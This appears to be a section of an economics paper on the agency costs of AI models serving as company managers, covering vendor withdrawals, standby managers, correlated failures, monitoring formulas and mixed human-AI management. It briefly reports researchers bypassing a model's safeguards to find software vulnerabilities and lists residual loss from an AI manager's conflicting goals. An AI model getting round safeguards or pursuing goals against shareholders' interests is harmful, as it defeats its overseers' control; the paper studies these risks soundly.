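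A company may have to move some of this even if it stays with its vendor. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down its services for storing prompts, testing models, and building agents on 30 November. It advised customers to move their prompts into their own software. Doing so would also make it easier to leave OpenAI. OpenAI is also ending a service that let customers train their own versions of its models. Existing versions will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

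Lost skills are harder to replace than instructions, which a company can copy overnight. It may need months to hire a finance director, who then needs time to learn the business. Managers who stay may also forget how to do the work if they only approve what the system proposes. The company would then depend on having some AI manager, and a rival vendor could exploit that dependence too.

### Withdrawal without warning

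On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

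Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considered the order unjustified because it found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The order affected customers whether or not it was justified, so a board that had chosen its vendor carefully could still have lost its AI manager on a Friday evening.

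Few companies could have built much around a three-day-old model, so the suspension is poor evidence of how much damage an interruption would do. The same order against a model that had run companies for a year would have done far more. Anthropic's other models remained available, which would have helped any customer that had tested one as a substitute. Customers who bought the model through another company's cloud also lost access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and promised to restore it on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible.

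### Retired versions

Vendors also withdraw models to replace them with newer ones. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.5 from those three products on 14 October 2026. Developers could keep using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. Two companies with the same AI manager could therefore have faced different deadlines if they had bought access in different ways.

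The length of notice also depends on how a customer buys the model. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before and brought it back, partly because some users needed more time to move their work. API customers get at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. OpenAI may shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

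Even with six months' notice, a company may be able to use a model as a manager for only a short time. OpenAI scheduled the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for removal from its API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. A board that spent the first four months testing the model would have one year of use before having to test a successor. A board can offer a departing human executive more money to stay. Similarly, OpenAI writes that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but a small company might not be able to afford it.

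When a vendor retires a model, the board also has a good opportunity to change vendors. Suppose moving to the vendor's next model costs $1 million and moving to a rival's costs $3 million. In an ordinary year, leaving costs the full $3 million. When the current model is retired, the company has to spend at least $1 million anyway, so leaving costs only $2 million more. A board that wants better terms should negotiate before it commits to the next version.

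### Refusal to supply

A vendor may also keep a model on the market but refuse to sell it to a particular customer. The coding tool Cursor had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX, which already owned the rival AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of the company for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service.

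The cutoff never happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, adds the newer Astra models, and places stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI obtained a higher price, as it would in a textbook hold-up.

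SpaceX was also unusually well placed to resist because it could fall back on a model it owned, which few retailers or manufacturers could do. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released their own model, Grok 4.5, in July.

A vendor's right to cancel after a takeover can also protect bad managers. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its present management and would be worth $110 million to a buyer who ran it better. If cancellation would reduce that value by $15 million, the buyer could be left with a company worth $95 million and may decide not to bid. Jensen and Meckling listed the sale of a company to better supervisors as one of the limits on managers' behaviour. A cancellation clause weakens that limit even if the vendor never uses it.

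### Changes in price or conduct

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that the Amazon researchers had found. It stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. If an AI manager took 10,000 actions a day and the classifier diverted 1 percent of them, a model the board might never have tested would decide 100 actions a day. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, so a company could find those actions in its records.

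Anthropic also changed how subscribers paid for Fable 5. Until 7 July, they could use it within their subscriptions for up to half of their weekly limits, and would then have to buy usage credits. After complaints online, Anthropic postponed the change to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Customers evidently had some influence, but they delayed the change by only five days.

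With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI manager's data might include unpublished profits or takeover plans, and a board that objected to this requirement would have had to choose a different model.

Anthropic gave safety reasons for the classifier and the data rule, and neither looks like an attempt to exploit dependent customers. But a company that had built its procedures around Fable 5 would still have had to accept both or pay to switch.

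### What a standby is worth

A company can protect itself against interruptions by keeping another manager ready. If losing its AI manager costs a company $50,000 a day, an interruption of 18 days, the length of time the controls on Fable 5 lasted, would cost $900,000. If the chance of one such interruption is 10 percent a year, the expected loss is $90,000 a year. An owner who cares only about average results should pay at most that much a year for a standby that takes over immediately and does the job equally well.

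Real standbys are worth less. Let p be the yearly chance of an interruption, D its length in days and c the loss per day. The standby needs t days to start, avoids a share r of the daily loss once it is running, and has a chance s of being unavailable for the same reason as the main manager. Its expected yearly value is

p(1 − s)rc(D − t).

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year of an 18-day interruption that costs $50,000 a day. A standby system that takes three days to start and then avoids 80 percent of the remaining loss is worth $60,000 a year if it is always available. If half of all interruptions also stop the standby, it is worth $30,000 a year.

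The $90,000 figure covers only interruptions. A tested alternative also lowers the cost of a permanent switch, which reduces the amount a vendor could extract through hold-up. If a standby cut the switching cost in the earlier example from $2 million to $500,000, the vendor could demand at most an extra $500,000 over the four years without losing the company as a customer. A company that fears a price increase more than an interruption might therefore pay more than $90,000 a year for a standby. A small company that could not survive a $900,000 loss might also pay more.

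### What the alternatives cost

A second vendor is the obvious standby, but the company would have to connect the second model to its systems, adapt its instructions and repeat its tests whenever either vendor updated its model. Both vendors might also be subject to the same government. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request before releasing it broadly on 9 July. The government had therefore restricted new models from two leading US vendors within about a month. Both measures affected new releases, so an older model that the company had already tested would have been a safer standby than either vendor's latest model.

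The developer of an open-weight model lets others download and run it. Once a company has a copy, the developer cannot switch that copy off or retire it. The company needs computers to run the model and engineers to maintain it, and has no vendor to call if the system fails. It may also have to accept a less capable manager. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged the leading ones by about four months.

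Suppose that each year of progress in AI makes a manager worth $600,000 a year more to the company. Using an open model that is always four months behind then costs the company $200,000 a year. If the company uses the open model only as a standby for 18 days, the lag costs about $10,000. On these figures, an open model makes more sense as a standby than as the permanent manager. The true cost could be larger or smaller, since the model's lag in running a company may differ from its lag in general capability.

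A company can also negotiate a longer notice period. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which it described as the maximum under their contract. If a company needs 60 days to move to another vendor, 76 days' notice would prevent any interruption, while 30 days' notice would leave it without a manager for a month and cost $1.5 million in the example. The vendor will probably charge for longer notice or ask the customer for a longer commitment. A notice period doesn't protect the company from a government order that takes effect the same evening.

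European law gives customers limited protection against dependence on a vendor. According to The Next Web, cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days since September 2025. These rules don't protect a customer whose vendor stops serving it, and it is unsettled whether they cover access to an AI model.

Human managers could take over without permission from any vendor. Employing two executives at $250,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, far more than the $90,000 that a perfect standby is worth. But the company may already employ people to approve the system's larger decisions. If two of them, at the same salary, spent a tenth of their time making decisions themselves to stay in practice, the extra cost would be $50,000 a year. For 18 days, they would still have to handle thousands of small decisions that the AI manager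 normally makes alone. They could perhaps postpone most of these and deal with payroll, urgent orders and the bank.

### One model in many companies

A shareholder with small stakes in many companies can face the same problem as the insurer whose customers all used one model. Suppose she owns shares in a hundred companies, each with a 10 percent chance of losing $900,000 in a year. If those losses all come from losing access to the model at the same time, the companies together have a 90 percent chance of losing nothing that year and a 10 percent chance of losing $90 million.

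The standard deviation, which measures how widely results vary around their average, shows how little diversification helps. Let σ be the standard deviation of one company's loss, n the number of companies, held in equal amounts, and ρ the correlation between any two companies' losses. The standard deviation of the average loss per company is

σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

In the example σ is $270,000. The table shows the result for different portfolios.

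| Correlation (ρ) | 1 company | 100 companies | 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $270,000 | $27,000 | $9,000 |
| 0.3 | $270,000 | $150,000 | $148,000 |
| 1 | $270,000 | $270,000 | $270,000 |

With a correlation of 0.3, buying shares in another 900 companies reduces the variation by only about 1 percent. Investors usually demand a higher return for risks they cannot diversify away, so companies that share a model may have to pay more for capital. The estimate that a standby is worth $90,000 a year also assumed an owner who ignores risk, which is less reasonable when many companies could fail together.

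Bad decisions can be correlated too. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that buy goods for consumers and sometimes misjudge what they want. These mistakes don't distort market prices if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if companies have the same AI manager, their mistakes could be correlated and fail to average out. For example, if a model systematically overvalued one kind of business, many companies might bid for such businesses at once and drive up prices.

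Investors could spread their money across companies that use different models, but only if companies disclosed which models they used. Even then, investors would have few leading vendors to spread it across, and those vendors may share a government, cloud providers and much of their training data. Shares in the vendor would be a poor hedge, because the vendor would probably lose money in the same crisis. Shares in its rivals might be a better hedge if customers switched to those rivals.

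An interruption that affects many companies at once could hurt each of them more or less than an interruption that affects it alone. If every airline's booking system stopped at once, some customers would wait instead of going to a competitor, so each airline would lose fewer sales. But an airline's suppliers and bank might have stopped as well, and thousands of companies would be trying to switch to the same few alternative vendors. A vendor that could take on a few extra customers might have to turn most of these companies away.

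No single board has much reason to consider the risk that companies using the same model will fail together. Choosing the most popular model may be best for each company, since other users will have found many of its faults. But each such choice makes joint failure more likely, and most of the harm falls on other companies' shareholders and on people who depend on those companies.

### Whether this is an agency cost

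An economist could object that these are ordinary supplier risks. A factory that loses electricity for 18 days also loses money, but nobody would call the loss an agency cost. Human executives can also fall ill or resign without warning, and they can demand a raise when they know they are hard to replace.

The objection is right about the suspension of Fable 5. An interruption of this kind is not residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's 1976 sense, because no manager made a decision that differed from what the shareholders wanted. The same is true of a simple price increase. Jensen and Meckling found agency costs in a company's contracts with its suppliers, but not every loss caused by a supplier is an agency cost.

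A vendor that changes the model's conduct also influences the manager's decisions. Unlike an electricity company that replaces a turbine, a vendor that retrains a model might change which acquisitions its customers make. If the new version makes worse decisions for the shareholders, the difference is residual loss. Gong describes a chain of delegation in which an institution relies on an agent, which relies on a model, data providers and other services that third parties control. The board may therefore have delegated some authority to a vendor whose interests differ from the shareholders'. For example, a vendor that charges for computing would earn more from a manager that deliberated longer than necessary, although there is no evidence that any vendor has designed one to do so.

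Dependence also affects agency costs indirectly. When it costs $3 million to replace the manager, the board tolerates up to $600,000 a year of avoidable loss. That loss comes from the manager's decisions, so it is an agency cost, even though the board accepts it because of a supplier contract. If a standby reduced the replacement cost to $1 million, the board would tolerate only $200,000 a year.

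A board choosing between a human and an AI manager has to count supplier risks. It should compare the $90,000 expected loss from interruptions with the cost of a human executive's illness or resignation. Unlike an interruption at the vendor, an executive's illness rarely stops other companies at the same time.

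## Adding up the costs

A board considering an AI manager needs a total cost for each arrangement it could choose. It cannot simply add monitoring, bonding, residual loss, specification, evaluation and vendor costs, because some of these overlap. It also has to classify the executive's salary correctly, since most of it is not an agency cost.

### Counting each cost once

Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition of monitoring already includes most of specification and evaluation. Their monitoring costs also include the costs of writing and enforcing the restrictions that lenders put in loan contracts, and the profit lost when a restriction blocks a good decision. A company therefore bears all three costs when it requires an AI manager to get approval before closing a product line.

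Suppose a company spends $1 million a year writing rules for its AI manager, $0.5 million testing it and $0.8 million reviewing its actions. All three are monitoring expenditures in the 1976 sense, and they total $2.3 million. Adding another $1.5 million for specification and evaluation would count the rule-writing and testing twice, giving an inflated total of $3.8 million. Gong writes that AI agents introduce new agency costs, verification costs and governance costs. Anyone adding these up would have to count verification either as an agency cost or as a separate item, but not both.

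A company can also count the same loss twice. The $4 million that a company lost when its AI manager cut maintenance as instructed is residual loss, so the board should not enter it again as a cost of bad specification. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes measuring an agent's loss against its mandate. A company that recorded only departures from the mandate would record no loss in this case and would have to add the $4 million separately. Either method works if the company uses it consistently.

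The cost of depending on a vendor can also be counted twice. If a board keeps a poor AI manager because switching is expensive, the avoidable loss is already part of the residual loss. If the board switches, it pays the switching cost and stops bearing the loss, so only one of the two belongs in the total.

Specification and evaluation are therefore old costs that have grown. Repeated testing also has a precedent, because owners have always had to assess new managers and a major update amounts to a new manager, although the vendor may choose when it starts. Bonding is old too, but the vendor now gives the guarantee. The vendor's influence over the manager's decisions is new, since no outside company could retrain a human chief executive overnight. It is also new that one manager could make the same mistake at hundreds of companies on the same day.

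### Salary and agency cost

An AI manager may cost much less than a chief executive, but most of that saving comes from the lower price of the work, not from lower agency costs. Jensen and Meckling hold the manager's money wage constant throughout their model, so agency costs are in addition to that wage. A sole owner who runs her own company has no agency costs, yet she still gives up the salary she could earn elsewhere.

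Part of executive pay is an agency cost, because monitoring includes pay policies. Suppose an executive would do the job for a guaranteed $3 million a year. The board cannot see how hard she works, so it offers a package that pays $1 million or $7 million depending on results. She thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and dislikes the risk, so she accepts only because the package averages $4 million. The extra $1 million is an agency cost because the company pays it to gain some control over her effort. If an equally good AI manager cost $0.5 million a year, the company would save an average of $3.5 million a year, but agency costs would fall by only $1 million. The other $2.5 million would come from paying less for the same work.

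The vendor's fee may contain an agency cost too. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies payments to a provider when the customer cannot be sure how well it does the work. Let T be the payment, c the provider's own cost and D the customer's expected cost of inspection. The customer pays T + D in total, of which

(T − c) + D

is the cost of not being able to see what the provider does. The paper calls T − c the provider's information rent. In an experiment that aimed to secure the best model available, this rent generally fell as the customer used a more detailed set of tests, but inspection costs had to be set against the gain. With a fee of $500,000, a provider's cost of $350,000 and inspection costs of $50,000, the agency cost would be $200,000. The company should not then enter the $50,000 a second time under evaluation. A vendor can also earn a high margin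 because it has few competitors, which is not an agency cost, and the invoice does not separate the two.

The full saving on pay still matters to the decision. Saving $2.5 million a year on the price of the work would leave shareholders better off even if agency costs rose by $2 million.

### The example recomputed

In the numerical example, the best amount of monitoring is

M* = (√(kL₀) − 1)/k,

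provided that kL₀ is greater than 1. From here on, M covers only supervision of a manager in office, and specification and evaluation have their own entries. The table shows what happens when an AI manager changes the unmonitored loss L₀ or the effectiveness of monitoring k. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year and are rounded.

| Case | L₀ | k | Monitoring | Remaining loss | Total | Room below 5.32 |
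|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 10 | 1 | 2.16 | 3.16 | 5.32 | – |
| AI, monitoring more effective | 10 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 2.91 | 2.41 |
| AI, monitoring less effective | 10 | 0.25 | 2.32 | 6.32 | 8.65 | None |
| AI, smaller unmonitored loss | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| AI, wider authority | 20 | 4 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 4.22 | 1.10 |

The last column shows the most the company can spend on specification, evaluation, bonding and vendor costs before the AI manager becomes more expensive than the human one. Human managers also need contracts, searches and references, so only spending beyond what those would cost counts toward this limit.

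The invented prices from earlier examples give an idea of how quickly these costs could use up the savings from an AI manager. A first evaluation that rules out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 costs $0.66 million, and repeating it after three updates costs $0.18 million. Two corrections to a bad instruction cost $0.4 million. A warranty adds $0.3 million to the vendor's price and pays back $0.1 million on average, for a net cost of $0.2 million. Interruptions cost an average of $0.09 million. These costs total $1.53 million. If monitoring is four times as effective as before, the AI manager saves the company $2.41 million a year before these costs and $0.88 million after them. A board that insisted on ruling out failure rates above 1 in 10,000 would pay $6.6 million for the first evaluation alone, which is more than two and a half years of the $2.41 million saving.

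With $1.53 million of additional costs, the AI manager breaks even when monitoring and remaining loss total $3.79 million. That requires k to rise from 1 to about 2.2 if L₀ stays at 10, or L₀ to fall from 10 to about 5.7 if k stays at 1. An AI manager that is no more honest or competent than the executive it replaces, and no easier to supervise, therefore leaves shareholders with higher agency costs.

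Nobody knows k for an AI manager. Complete records and cheap automated checks would raise it, while false records, shared blind spots and the absence of deterrence would lower it. The risk is lopsided, because quadrupling k saves 2.41 but dividing it by four adds about 3.3. A board that thought these two outcomes equally likely would expect a total of 5.78 if it learned the true value of k before setting its budget, and about 5.85 if it had to set the budget first. Both totals exceed the 5.32 under the human manager, even before the additional costs.

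The amount spent on monitoring is a poor guide to how well it works. The formula for the best amount can also be written as

M* = √(L₀/k) − 1/k.

Its derivative with respect to k is

1/k² − √L₀/(2k√k),

which is positive for small k, zero at k = 4/L₀ and negative beyond that. Spending is therefore highest at k = 4/L₀, where it reaches the earlier ceiling of 25 percent of L₀. With L₀ = 10, the peak is 2.5, at k = 0.4. When monitoring achieves very little, the board buys little of it, and when monitoring is very effective, a little is enough.

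So two companies can have the same monitoring budget for opposite reasons. With L₀ = 10, a board spends 1.33 both when k is 4 and when k is about 0.14, but the company loses 1.58 in the first case and 8.42 in the second. If a company announces that its monitoring bill has fallen from 2.16 to 1.33 since it appointed an AI manager, shareholders cannot tell whether supervision has become easy or nearly useless. They would also need evidence about the losses, such as the number of harmful actions that an independent audit found.

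### Cheaper control and wider authority

When control becomes cheaper, a board has reason to delegate more, which raises the amount at stake. Energy economists call a similar effect rebound, as when people with more efficient cars drive more.

At the best level of monitoring, total cost is 2√(L₀/k) − 1/k. Differentiating this with respect to L₀ gives

1/√(kL₀),

the cost of adding one more dollar to the unmonitored loss. With L₀ = 10, that cost is about 32 cents when k is 1 and 16 cents when k is 4. Suppose the board could let the manager negotiate leases, which would add $1 million to the unmonitored loss and earn the company $200,000. The change would cost the company about $300,000 in the first case and $150,000 in the second, so the board should allow it only in the second.

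If the company widens the AI manager's authority until L₀ reaches 20, its total rises from 2.91 to 4.22, which cancels more than half of the 2.41 saved by better monitoring. At an L₀ of about 31, the whole saving is gone. Jensen and Meckling expected something similar as companies grow, because a larger organisation is probably harder to monitor.

Shareholders still gain if the wider authority earns the company more than the additional 1.31 in agency costs. But the board would be wrong to assume that monitoring will work as well on the new decisions as on the old ones. Automated checks that catch overpriced orders may reveal little about an acquisition. If k fell back to 1 when L₀ doubled, the total would be 7.94, much more than the original total under the human manager.

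One safeguard is to widen authority only as evidence accumulates. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) sets a limit on the share of each class of tasks that an AI system may handle, and the limit rises with evidence that the system handles that class well. A board using this rule could let its manager set most prices after a year of good results while keeping all acquisition decisions for itself. The paper treats where to assign reviewers as a separate decision. Reviewers should work where checking improves results most, because a reviewer who rechecks a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile one.

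Boards may also delegate too much for reasons unrelated to the cost of control. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* presents a model in which people hand some decisions to machines even though human input would improve those decisions.

### Human, AI and mixed management

The feasible choices are a human manager, an AI manager, and a human manager supported by an AI system. The best choice may vary. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) attributes to Jensen the view that conflicts of interest cost different amounts under different forms of organisation, and that different activities therefore end up with different forms.

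Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model what happens to a person's effort when an AI system shares the work. A company can choose among several projects that look alike. The best one for shareholders is worth B to them and βb to the executive. The executive's favourite is worth b to her and αB to shareholders. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the two sides' interests are closer. (This α is not the founder's shareholding.) At least one project is so bad that nobody would choose without knowing more about the projects.

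The executive learns which project is which with probability e, and raising e costs her effort. The AI system learns it with probability E, at no extra cost, and then recommends the project that is best for shareholders. If the executive has the final say, she picks her favourite when she can identify it and otherwise follows the AI system. Shareholders receive on average

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

If the AI system has the final say, the company uses her recommendation only when the system has found nothing, and shareholders receive

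EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose her effort costs her e²/2. She then chooses e = (1 − βE)b if she decides and e = (1 − E)b if the system decides. She therefore puts in less effort when the system decides, unless her interests match the shareholders'. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". A better AI system reduces her effort under both arrangements.

The table applies the model with invented values of B = 10, α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and b = 0.8.

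| Chance that the AI system finds the best project (E) | Human alone | Human decides with AI support | AI decides, human as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.40 | 6.32 | 6.10 |
| 0.6 | 6.40 | 7.12 | 7.02 |
| 0.9 | 6.40 | 8.56 | 9.06 |

Working alone, the executive identifies the projects 80 percent of the time. A weak AI system makes the shareholders worse off even though it is free, because she relies on it and her success rate drops to 72 percent if she makes the final decision and 64 percent if the AI does. The company does best if she keeps the final say when the system is moderately good and the AI decides when it is very good. In the second case, her success rate is only 8 percent and her presence as a fallback adds 0.06 to what the AI would achieve alone, so the company might as well stop paying for that fallback.

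The model also implies that if a person's effort depends strongly on which AI system the company chooses, the company may prefer a less reliable system than it could have, to keep her working. It may even prefer a system biased towards projects she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid its recommendations. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. Paying an executive for finding good projects herself would probably be more pleasant for everyone than motivating her with a biased system.

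Athey and colleagues leave out the costs of instructing, testing and supervising the AI system, and in their basic model they assume that the system always recommends what is best for shareholders when it knows the answer. Both simplifications favour the AI. In the last row of the table, giving the AI authority yields only 0.50 more than having a human decide with AI support. If giving the system the final say added 0.60 in testing and supervision costs, the human should decide.

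Mixed management also has costs. The company keeps paying the executive's salary, and it now has two delegations to supervise. In the chain that Kurz and colleagues describe, the wealth manager is both the client's agent and the AI system's principal, and considers the costs of computing and supervision when assessing the service. An executive in that position has a reason to skimp on checking, since it takes her time and the shareholders bear most of the damage from a mistake.

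*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can pass on an AI system's output with or without verifying it. In its numerical examples, rewarding observable verification makes more workers check the output and reduces the harm from delegating too much, although the effect depends on the worker's abilities. A board could reward its executive for errors she finds in the system's proposals. Counting her approvals would not work, as the silent approvals in code review show.

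An executive can also lose control while keeping the right to decide. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an AI system selects three acquisition targets out of five hundred and describes the advantages of each, an executive who picks one of the three has made only a small part of the decision. The company would be paying for mixed management while bearing many of the risks of an AI manager. A board could test for this by having the executive occasionally work through a decision before seeing the system's options.

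### Who bears the costs

Under the 1976 theorem, a founder who sells shares but stays on as manager bears the agency costs that buyers expect. An AI manager sells no shares, but the same reasoning applies to a founder who appoints one and then sells the company. Suppose the company would be worth $100 million without agency costs, and buyers expect these costs to reduce its value by $10 million under a human manager and by $6 million under an AI manager. The founder would receive $94 million if she appointed the AI, compared with $90 million if she appointed a human. If agency costs under the AI turn out to be $9 million, the buyers will have overpaid by $3 million.

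Agency costs would keep some founders from ever starting a business. Jensen and Meckling remark in a footnote that one could say the project bears these costs, since nobody will undertake a project that cannot cover them. If AI managers were cheap to control, some small businesses that could not afford a hired manager might become worth starting.

When a listed company switches to an AI manager, its shareholders at the time bear any expected rise in agency costs and gain from any expected fall. If investors expect these costs to rise permanently by $0.5 million a year and discount future costs at 10 percent a year, the company loses $5 million of value when they learn of the switch. Shareholders cannot avoid the loss by selling afterwards, because buyers will pay less. Later buyers bear a loss only if the costs turn out higher than the market expected.

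The directors who decide on the switch have much less reason than a founder to keep agency costs down. If they own 1 percent of the company between them, they bear $50,000 of the $5 million. Jensen and Meckling did not analyze large companies whose managers own little or no stock, which they left for a future paper. An AI manager owns none, so the directors' shareholdings and reputations matter more.

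Lenders can lose even when an AI manager serves the shareholders perfectly. Suppose a company owes $80 million and must choose between two projects. The safe one will leave it with $100 million. The risky one is equally likely to leave it with $150 million or $20 million, an average of $85 million. Shareholders keep what remains after the debt is paid and lose nothing further if the company cannot pay.

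| Project | Average for shareholders ($ million) | Average for lenders ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Risky | 35 | 50 | 85 |

An AI manager told to maximise shareholder value would choose the risky project, although it destroys $15 million on average. A human executive might reject it because she would lose future salary if the company went bankrupt, so she shares some of the lenders' caution. Jensen and Meckling suggest that her wage contract resembles a debt the company owes her. An AI manager has no salary to lose, so it would lack the excessive caution that costs diversified shareholders money, but lenders would also lose the protection that caution gives them.

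Lenders who expected the risky project would lend less or charge more, and the shareholders would then bear the $15 million themselves. Lenders who made their loans before the company appointed an AI manager could not adjust the terms. They could have protected themselves by restricting the company's conduct, but Jensen and Meckling note that complete protection would require rules so detailed that the lenders would almost have to run the company. An AI manager might make such protection easier, because a loan contract could require the lender's consent to any change in the manager's written objectives, though it is uncertain whether lenders will ask for this.

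Customers, neighbours and other outsiders have the least protection, since many of them never agreed to any terms. When an AI manager causes more harm than the company can pay for, outsiders bear the rest. Suppose half of the expected loss in the numerical example falls on outsiders who cannot recover it. With k = 1, a board that counts only the shareholders' half of the loss minimises M + 5/(1 + M) and spends 1.24 on monitoring instead of 2.16. The remaining loss rises from 3.16 to 4.47, and outsiders bear 2.24 of it. The shareholders' costs fall to 3.47, but the total for everyone rises from 5.32 to 5.71.

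Darapaneni and colleagues note that some actions by AI agents benefit outsiders, and that a full account would subtract those benefits. They add that when an agent acts across several organisations, parties who never signed the delegation may bear its costs. A comparison that counts only shareholders' costs will therefore make an AI manager look better than it should if its mistakes fall mainly on other people.

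### The likely direction of each cost

The directions in the table are relative to a human manager with the same authority.

| Cost | Likely direction | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Each check becomes cheaper; total spending could rise or fall | Records are reliable, monitors do not share the manager's weaknesses, and people can handle the alerts | Moderate for software development; none for executives |
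| Bonding | The manager's own guarantees disappear; the vendor's replace some of them | Vendors accept liability well above their fees, and insurers offer cover | Strong in theory; documented exclusions in insurance, but little information on prices |
| Residual loss from self-interest | Falls | Training leaves no unassigned goals that conflict with the shareholders' interests | Mixed: small trials and the July 2026 break-in |
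| Residual loss from mistakes | Uncertain on average, with a greater chance of very large losses | Someone notices and stops repeated errors early | Theory and invented examples; few business trials |
| Specification | Rises | Models cannot reliably infer what the board left out | A mathematical result and small simulations |
| Evaluation | Rises | Models change often, failures are rare but expensive, and companies do not share tests | Good on the cost and flaws of tests; none on executive appointments |
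| Dependence on the vendor | Rises | Few tested substitutes exist, or switching is expensive | Documented withdrawals and restrictions; no measured losses at AI-managed companies |
| Losses borne by lenders and outsiders | May rise | The company has few assets or heavy debts, and others cannot adjust their terms | Theory only |
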